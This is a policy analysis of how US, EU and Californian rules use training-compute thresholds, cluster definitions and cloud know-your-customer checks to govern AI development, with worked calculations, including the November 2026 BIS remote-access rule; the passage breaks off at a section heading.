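In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed permanent criteria in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The draft kept the Order's threshold for models but raised the link speed for clusters from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). It also specified that companies should calculate computing power "without sparsity", which settled part of the counting problem, but the definition still gave no bit length. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would report quarterly on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then send questions.

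The definition quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* also differs in not requiring the machines to be in the same data centre, which matters more for sharding.

California's legislature had already passed a similar definition in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. The bill kept the Order's thresholds of 100 Gbit/s and 10²⁰ operations per second but dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Operators of clusters that met the definition would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to its definition of a cluster.

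| Text | Link speed | Computing power, in operations per second | Must the machines share a data centre? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Over 100 Gbit/s | At least 10²⁰ | No | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Commerce proposal | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10²⁰, without sparsity | No | Not final when the Order ended |

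Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s at each of two sites and trains one model on all of them. Each site can perform at most 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, and the two together can perform 1.2 × 10²⁰. Under the Order, the sites would have been two clusters, neither large enough to report. With a 400 Gbit/s link between them, they could have been one cluster under both SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal. With a 200 Gbit/s link, they could have been one cluster only under SB 1047.

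Even this depends on how one reads the definitions. "Data center networking" may or may not include long-distance fibre. It is also unclear whether to count the speed of each connection or the total speed of all connections between two sites, which may be linked by many parallel fibres.

Dropping the requirement that a cluster sit in a single data centre can also make the cluster too large. Big cloud companies have very fast links between their own sites. Because connections count transitively, a chain of these links could join a company's data centres in several countries into one cluster. A report on that cluster would show how much computing power the company had but not where it trained its models. The Order's single-site definition made the reported "location" meaningful, but it missed training runs spread across several sites.

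President Trump revoked the Order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the proposal, so the government never had to settle these questions.

### Why the definition ages

A rule based on link speed becomes less accurate as training methods come to need less bandwidth. Charles and colleagues estimate that ordinary data parallelism for a model the size of Llama 3 needs a link just above the Commerce proposal's 300 Gbit/s, whereas DiLoCo needs 34 Gbit/s or less. In the two-site example, if the company had used DiLoCo, the sites would have counted as separate clusters under all three definitions, even though they were training one model. The company might choose a slower link to save money, without trying to avoid the rule.

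Meanwhile, ordinary networks are getting faster. Links of 100 Gbit/s were already common in data centres when Biden signed the Order, and the Commerce Department tripled the limit within a year. Steptoe reports that the bureau expected to keep updating its criteria, but changing the limit cannot solve both problems. A higher limit keeps ordinary data centres out of the definition but misses more low-communication training, while a lower one includes more of that training along with many machines used for other purposes.

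Slower links barely change the amount of arithmetic in a training run, so the chips used remain a better indication of the run's size than the network connecting them. The 2023 export rule moved in this direction by dropping the bandwidth test and keeping the test of arithmetic speed. A reporting rule cannot simply drop its network test, because it has to define which chips to count together. If it counts them by owner instead, it will include chips that never work on the same model and miss runs that several owners share.

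### What link speed is still good for

Link speed is easy to measure because the figures are in product manuals, purchase orders and network diagrams, and an inspector can count ports and cables without a special mechanism inside the chip. But to find out which machines are training the same model, an inspector has to see the company's software or records.

A link test can also exempt businesses that have many chips but no large training cluster. A company might run 100,000 chips across hundreds of small sites near its customers to answer their questions. If the sites have only modest connections to each other, a definition based on links will not count them as one cluster. The computing limit already excludes most ordinary data centres, so the link test mainly helps owners with a lot of scattered capacity.

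Fast links still make training cheaper and easier. DeepSeek designed its model around the network, and DiLoCo produces a slightly worse model when it uses many replicas. Developers with a choice therefore have good reason to put their largest runs on machines that a link test would count as one cluster.

Running a finished model also benefits from fast links. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of V3 in which every chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts (the eight that the router picks and one that all tokens use) as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way there and two on the way back:

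3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

The chips alternate between two such groups through 61 layers, which takes at least 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With links of 900 GB/s in each direction, as in one of Nvidia's newer systems, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Both speeds are theoretical maximums, but the difference gives companies that sell access to large models a strong reason to buy fast links, even if training comes to need them less. A link test would then cover many clusters that mainly serve customers, and officials would have to ask the owners which ones they also use for training.

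## Laws that count the whole training run: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The European Union and California regulate trained models rather than the clusters that train them. Both add up the compute that went into a model, regardless of where the chips were or how fast the links between sites were, and place duties on the model's developer. These laws therefore do not require regulators to decide which machines count as one cluster, but they depend on the developer to know the total and report it honestly.

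### Thresholds and duties

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The July 2026 version, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps the original figure. A model above this threshold is normally classed as a model "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is usually whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market, even from abroad.

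Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training content. The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model belongs in this group if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B is above that threshold and INTELLECT-1 is below it.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every "frontier developer" to publish a short report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, one whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state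 summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Over 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Compute counted | Everything that contributes to the model's capabilities before release | The original run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Who has the duties | The provider that puts the model on the EU market | The person who trained the model or began to train it |
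| Notice that a model has crossed the threshold | Within two weeks | Not required |

New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement.

Llama 3 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold but well below California's, which is ten times the EU's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, training compute would grow from the EU threshold to California's in about 20 months.

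### What the Commission adds up

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the main training run (pre-training) and any later training.

It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes, unless the data are publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

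When a developer combines the weights of several models, the compute used to train all of them counts toward the total. A developer using DiLoCo therefore could not lower the total by describing the replicas as separate models.

Reinforcement learning probably falls under the general rule too, although the Commission does not discuss sites that only generate attempted answers. Leaving out those sites could greatly understate the total. In INTELLECT-2, counting only the model updates would have missed four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute.

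Providers may leave out of the count safety tests, failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned, and recalculating activations to save memory. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. SB 53 names the kinds of training that count but does not go into this detail or mention synthetic data.

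### One run on three sites, counted two ways

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed they achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. The same can be done with sites.

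Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using H100s in Finland, Texas and Japan. The Commission lists an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second. The Japanese site joins ten days late and has the slowest link, so its chips are idle more often than the others.

| Site | Chips | Days | Share of peak speed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 4,000 | 60 | 42% | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
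| Texas | 3,000 | 60 | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Japan | 2,000 | 50 | 35% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total | 9,000 | | | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

No site reaches 10²⁵ by itself, but the run as a whole is well above it.

The second method starts from the model's architecture. The provider multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which for an ordinary large language model comes to about 6ND (here N is the number of weights):

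6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This calculation requires a complete count of the tokens, so someone has to know how much text every site processed. It can be done without information about the sites' chips or running times.

Each method has its own sources of error, and in the hardware method the uncertain figure is usually U. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, but Meta's chips reached 38 to 43%. A provider that assumed 50% when the true figure was 40% would overstate the total by a quarter.

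The common mistake with the architecture method is using the wrong number of weights. The Commission offers the 6ND shortcut only for some "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Applying the shortcut to all its weights gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold, but the correct total is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

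### What an outsider can check

Sharding therefore gives a developer no legal advantage, but outsiders rarely have the compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on compute totals that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them or find undisclosed runs.

The EU requires a provider to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total, which matters for runs that add chips along the way. In the notice, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that number.

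California's SB 53 requires less disclosure than the EU AI Act. The report that developers must publish with each new model includes details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute, so readers cannot tell how close the model is to the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer that wrongly believes it is below the threshold may publish nothing. The legislature seems to have seen this problem. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and its criteria include whether someone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

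With access to records, a regulator could compare the two estimates. In the example, the architecture method gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company produced chip records only for Finland, those records would account for less than half of that total, and the regulator would know to ask about other sites. But records for Finland and Texas would account for 82%, and the missing 18% is small enough to pass as ordinary error under the 30% rule. The comparison would therefore reveal a large missing site more reliably than a small one.

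The margin also creates uncertainty near the threshold, because a provider could estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.04 × 10²⁵.

This check is harder if the developer rents its sites from several cloud providers, some of them abroad. It fails if the developer understates the number of tokens and withholds the matching chip records, because the two false totals then agree.

### Who is the developer when many parties contribute?

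Under the EU guidelines, if a consortium has a model developed by various people or organisations and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. For a run like Covenant-72B, the provider would probably be Covenant AI, which designed and released the model. The guidelines don't clearly cover a network with no coordinator, and an authority would probably start with whoever offered the model to the public.

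Above 10²⁵ FLOP, that party would have duties it might struggle to meet. It would have to secure the model's physical infrastructure, which in an open run is strangers' servers, each holding a full copy of the weights. The Commission also regards theft of the weights as a serious incident that the provider must report. Under SB 53, such a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

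SB 53 is harder to apply to a group. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If fifty participants each supplied a fiftieth of 10²⁶ operations, none would have used that much alone. A court might decide that the organiser had used all of it, since the participants' chips were working on its behalf, but the definition leaves this unclear. The law combines the revenue of affiliated companies but has no matching rule for their compute. In any case, an organiser with little revenue would avoid the duties of a large developer.

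A different gap appears when companies train a model one after another. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated one adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second added only 31% of the original compute. Neither would clearly have to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, however, and the Commission can look at whether the change was significant in other ways.

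### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

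The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests, on safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects, so the requests may not have tested any developer's total training compute.

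After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could end a company's sales in the EU but would not remove copies of published weights that people had already downloaded.

A tip from an employee may be more useful than an evaluation for checking how much compute went into a model. An engineer on the project may know the number of weights and tokens, whereas testing shows what the model can do but not how many operations were used to train it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower tool and appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, whose alerts can lead the Commission to classify a model as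 posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but it does not require an audit of the compute total. How much Illinois's audits add will depend on whether auditors are allowed to see training records from every site, including rented ones.

### Is training compute still a good guide to capability?

Even an accurate total may be less informative about a model than it once was. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that developers can now improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. As an illustration rather than a measurement, the paper suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing per answer. The EU threshold does not count this extra computing because it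 happens after release.

Distillation also weakens the link. Suppose a developer trains a model of 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Llama 3 generated one trillion of those tokens, which only the developer can access. Training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the text takes about 0.8 × 10²⁴, so the total counted under the EU rules is 2.6 × 10²⁴. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3 do not count, although some of Llama 3's abilities pass to the smaller model.

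*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference, the computing used to run a model, in any measure of performance. This would be hard to turn into a threshold because a developer cannot know before training how much computing its customers will use for each answer, and the same model might exceed the limit for one customer but not for another.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that the measure is rough. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but prefers it for now because it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Providers can also estimate it before the model exists, when its abilities cannot yet be tested. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues support thresholds if regulators also test models and monitor them after release, and that Erben and colleagues have proposed a method for measuring cumulative compute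 and updating the EU figure. Ansari himself considers thresholds useful for a first screening but insufficient alone.

The EU threshold already works partly in this way. The provider of a model above it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk based on other evidence. The Commission could use that power to cover a strong distilled model if someone brings the model to its attention.

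Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Growth in training runs is a reason to raise the threshold, so that it again covers only the most advanced models. Distillation and heavier use of inference are reasons to lower it, because they let models trained with less compute do more.

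## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing, and the US remote-access rule of November 2026

The EU and California depend on developers to add up their own training compute. Cloud providers could supply a second set of figures, because they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, would require providers to check who their customers are and, in some versions, what those customers do with the chips.

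### From a proposal to a draft rule

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose such a scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Above a certain amount of compute, providers would have to check customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. The government would set this threshold with industry and revise it over time to cover developers of frontier models but not smaller customers. Egan and Heim see an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing or cut it off at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip. The scheme would need officials who understand the industry, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules for it to keep working.

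In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a version of know-your-customer rules that covered only foreign customers. US cloud providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had 15 days to tell the department about any foreign customer's work that they knew could produce a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity.

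The draft left the technical definition of such a model for later. Until the department chose a definition, the default was Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the Order's tests, which had the same weakness when a run was divided between sites.

President Trump revoked the Order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and this removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a different order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, but the department had not made them binding either.

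A cloud provider's records can show only an upper limit on a customer's training compute, because the customer may use the chips for other work. Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers also don't cover developers that train on their own chips, as Google does.

### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing a training run so that each part stays below a threshold, as someone might keep each bank deposit below the amount that a bank must report. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that divided training defeats compute thresholds. If developers can spread a run over many sites and owners, each provider sees only a small job, and nobody has a record of the total to which the legal threshold applies.

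In her report on the subject, Lynette Bye replies that few firms own the chips and that providers can share information. A regulator would therefore need records from a manageable number of companies, and combining those records could show a total that no single company sees.

Which argument is stronger depends on the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, a 90-day run takes about 32,500 H100s to reach the 10²⁶ operations in California's law and about 3,250 to reach the EU's 10²⁵. Few companies can rent out a large part of 32,500 chips, so Bye's reply is strong at California's threshold. Ball's objection is stronger at the EU's, because many more companies can rent out part of 3,250. It will also become stronger at 10²⁶ if decentralised runs keep growing.

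Emmanouil Seferis and Tim Fist argued in 2025 that structuring can be detected. The basic calculation is a sum across providers. Suppose three providers find that the same customer used 5 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations over the same months. No single provider has seen the customer pass 10²⁶, but their combined records show 1.2 × 10²⁶.

To do this sum, someone has to receive all three records. US banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and suspicious patterns of smaller ones, to a single office in the Treasury Department, where an analyst can compare reports from different banks. Cloud providers have no equivalent office to report to. They could exchange records directly, but each would then learn who its rivals' customers are, which is a reason to send the records to a government office instead.

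The providers also need to know that they are dealing with the same customer. A company may rent chips through subsidiaries or resellers for ordinary business reasons, so identity checks have to establish who owns the account holder. The office would also need a way to distinguish training from other work, because a company that trains a model with one provider and serves customers through two others would produce the same total as a company that trains one model on all three. The total is therefore a reason to question the customer, and the answer would still need checking. A provider abroad might not have to supply its records.

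### What the November 2026 rule requires

The US government's next KYC rule used export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release dated 15 November, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The bureau filed the rule for publication on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", which is binding while the agency collects comments.

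The rule responds to a change in where AI chips were going. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of such chips as US controls on China tightened.

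The main provision is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. These "restricted companies", as they are called here, have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

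If a data centre buys its chips lawfully and later begins to serve restricted companies above the limit, its owner or operator must also get a licence, even though the chips have not moved. US export rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a company cannot use that exception for chips in a foreign-made server if it knows about the restricted use.

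Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027, and an application still pending on that date does not satisfy the requirement.

Another provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports covering each shipment. According to the National Law Review (2026), the reports list the parties, product, quantity, TPP and date, so they form a partial chip register. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for certain approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).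 The rule also tightens checks on chip factories and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100's TPP, its speed times the bit length, is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The limit therefore corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

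Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the limit. Because the limit is set in TPP, it doesn't loosen as chips get faster, as a limit on the number of chips would have.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order. The limit is also low compared with actual training clusters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take 127 days to match V3's training compute and more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

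Covenant-72B is an exception. An average of 24.4 peers took part in each training round, each with eight B200s, for a total of about 195 chips, or 7 million TPP. A Chinese company could have rented all of those chips from a single foreign data centre and trained a 72-billion-weight model in three months without putting the data centre over the limit.

Unlike the EU and Californian thresholds, this limit applies to capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A company with access to 700 H100s for a year could perform about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of peak speed and stay below the limit, while a company with access to 800 for a day would exceed it, though it could perform only 2.7 × 10²², less than 1/300 as many. Capacity is easier to check because a supplier can ask about it before delivering the chips, when nobody knows how much computing the customer will do. A capacity limit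 also covers customers who only run models. This suits the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models that could support weapons design, espionage or cyber attacks.

### When two data centres count as one

The bureau adds up the computing power that restricted companies can use at one data centre or across "linked data centers". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the term covers facilities whose physical or digital network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds that the facilities must do this "as a unified whole".

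Suppose two data centres in Malaysia each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each provides 400 × 15,832 = 6.3 million TPP, a little over half the limit. If they are linked, the total is 12.7 million, and a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send more chips to either one.

This definition avoids two weaknesses of the one in Executive Order 14110. It does not require the machines to share a building, and it sets no minimum link speed, so it need not become obsolete as training methods need less bandwidth. The clearest case is a product like WhiteFibre's two-site cluster, whose sites would almost certainly count as linked if a company offered the same arrangement abroad.

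The definition may also cover much of a large cloud company's foreign network, because such companies routinely copy data and move work between their sites. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 had a similar problem with chains of fast links. The consequences are milder here because the bureau counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether their capacity might be added together, and whether to separate the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest.

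The wording is less clear about a customer that rents from two unconnected providers and trains one model on both. The customer's software makes the two sites work together, perhaps with a method such as DiLoCo, but the sites themselves do not share resources or balance workloads. The more natural reading is that "linked" describes the facilities, which would leave the two rentals separate. One could also argue that the internet is "digital networking infrastructure" and that the software makes the two sites operate as one.

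Even the broader reading would be hard to apply, because whether a licence is needed depends on what the supplier or operator knows. Each provider could truthfully say that it gives the customer 6.3 million TPP. Unless the customer told them about the other rental, neither would have reason to apply for a licence. If the bureau found out by other means, it could perhaps act, since WilmerHale notes that the bureau can notify an individual company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. But the rule does not make providers pool their records, which was necessary in the earlier example with three providers.

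A second uncertainty is whether an operator must add up the access it gives to separate restricted companies at one site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "companies" in the rule's summary but to "an entity" in its explanation of the control, so the wording supports either view.

The following table applies these readings to data centres outside the United States that rent H100s to Chinese companies.

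| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One site, one customer, 700 chips | 11.1 million | No |
| One site, one customer, 800 chips | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Two linked sites, one customer, 400 chips at each | 12.7 million together | Yes |
| Two unconnected providers, one customer, 400 chips from each | 6.3 million each | Probably not |
| One site, two unrelated customers, 400 chips each | 6.3 million each, 12.7 million together | Unclear |

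### Who has to check whom

The rule requires the company that sells the chips to ask the data centre about its customers. The data centre must find out who those customers are, who owns them and, in some cases, whom they serve. Egan and Heim proposed that providers report high-risk customers to the government. Under the rule, companies mostly keep the information in their own records, and the bureau learns of a customer when someone applies for a licence or claims an exemption.

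A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Under US export law, being aware that such use is highly probable counts as knowledge (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If a data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers, the new rule also requires the supplier to treat this as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves the matter before shipping, the bureau presumes that it knew of the restricted use. Without this presumption, a supplier could reduce its legal risk by not asking about the customers.

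The ownership checks are broader than the licence requirement. Data centres and suppliers must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries, but the licence requirement depends on where a company's headquarters or ultimate parent is located. The checks would identify a Singaporean company with a 20% Chinese shareholder, but on this wording it would not be a restricted company. Jones Day describes the licence requirement more broadly, as including companies that persons in the listed countries own or control. If that reading is right, the difference between the checks and the licence requirement is much smaller.

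The rule also covers intermediaries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the bureau's explanation includes a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a restricted company, participates in training them, or provides models to it. If a Chinese company hired contractors in several countries to train parts of one model, each contractor would be participating in the training, so its share could count as computing for the Chinese company. A licence would still be necessary only where a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provided more than 12 million TPP.

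To answer such questions, a data centre may have to ask its customers about their own customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to rewrite contracts for this purpose. A supplier that delivers chips without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will require one, so the recipient cannot easily claim that it did not know the rule.

All of this depends on honest answers. The presumption covers a data centre that doesn't answer, but the supplier may accept a false answer that looks complete. An outside record of where the chips are and who uses them would help expose a false answer.

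### Recommender systems and data centres in the United States

No licence is needed if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which videos or products to show. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which requires the company to design and use the system exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content. A system that generates new content does not qualify. Anyone relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to the bureau.

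The exemption could matter a great deal, because companies can run recommender systems and train language models on the same chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that the data-centre company DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If the bureau accepted that most of the computing there was for recommender systems, much of the largest concentration of rented chips could fall outside the rule. Chris McGuire, an export-control analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, warns that a broad reading of the exemption would create a very large loophole.

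To verify the claim, an inspector would need to know what software the chips were running. A data centre that serves recommendations to millions of users has different traffic from one that trains a language model, but the customer could use the chips differently from one week to the next. The word "exclusively" helps because any training of a language model on those chips would end the exemption, but someone would have to detect the training.

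The second gap, as ChinaTalk points out, is that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. This is because the bureau's licences apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, not to chips delivered from one American state to another. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the point. The 2024 draft would have covered part of this gap by requiring US providers to identify their foreign customers.

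American companies that operate data centres abroad get no such exemption. A US cloud company could receive chips in Malaysia without the country licence if its supplier reported the shipments, but it would need a licence under the main provision to serve restricted companies there above the limit.

### Does the bureau have the authority?

For years the bureau told cloud companies that export controls did not apply to renting out computing power. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, and so exports nothing.

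The new rule attaches the duty to the chips. When a data centre starts to provide restricted companies with computing above the limit, the bureau treats this as a change in the chips' use, and therefore as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs a licence. This claim is fairly ordinary for new shipments, since export law has long let officials stop a sale because of what the buyer will do with the product. It is bolder for chips that have been in the same building, with the same owner, for two years, because the only change is a rental contract, which the earlier opinions placed outside the bureau's authority.

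Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The bill would extend the export-control statute to remote access through the cloud, but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had pressed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the statute. The firm considers it unclear whether the bureau has authority for every part of the new rule. The bureau's support for the bill gives anyone who challenges the rule in court an obvious argument that the bureau lacked authority, but it does not settle the question, because an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has.

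The bureau also now maintains that an older rule already covered some chips whose computing power went to Chinese customers. That rule, from October 2023, restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats the bureau's claim as a retroactive ban on such rentals and predicts that it will surprise many companies. WilmerHale describes a narrower position, under which the older rule applies if the restricted company bought the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data centre's total computing power. The bureau urges companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

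According to WilmerHale, a data centre that had rented 60% of its capacity to one Chinese company since 2024 might have been involved in a violation, while one that had rented 10% probably would not. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier deployments significant but "contestable", and the earlier advisory opinions give operators a reasonable defence.

### How much computing the rule could cut off

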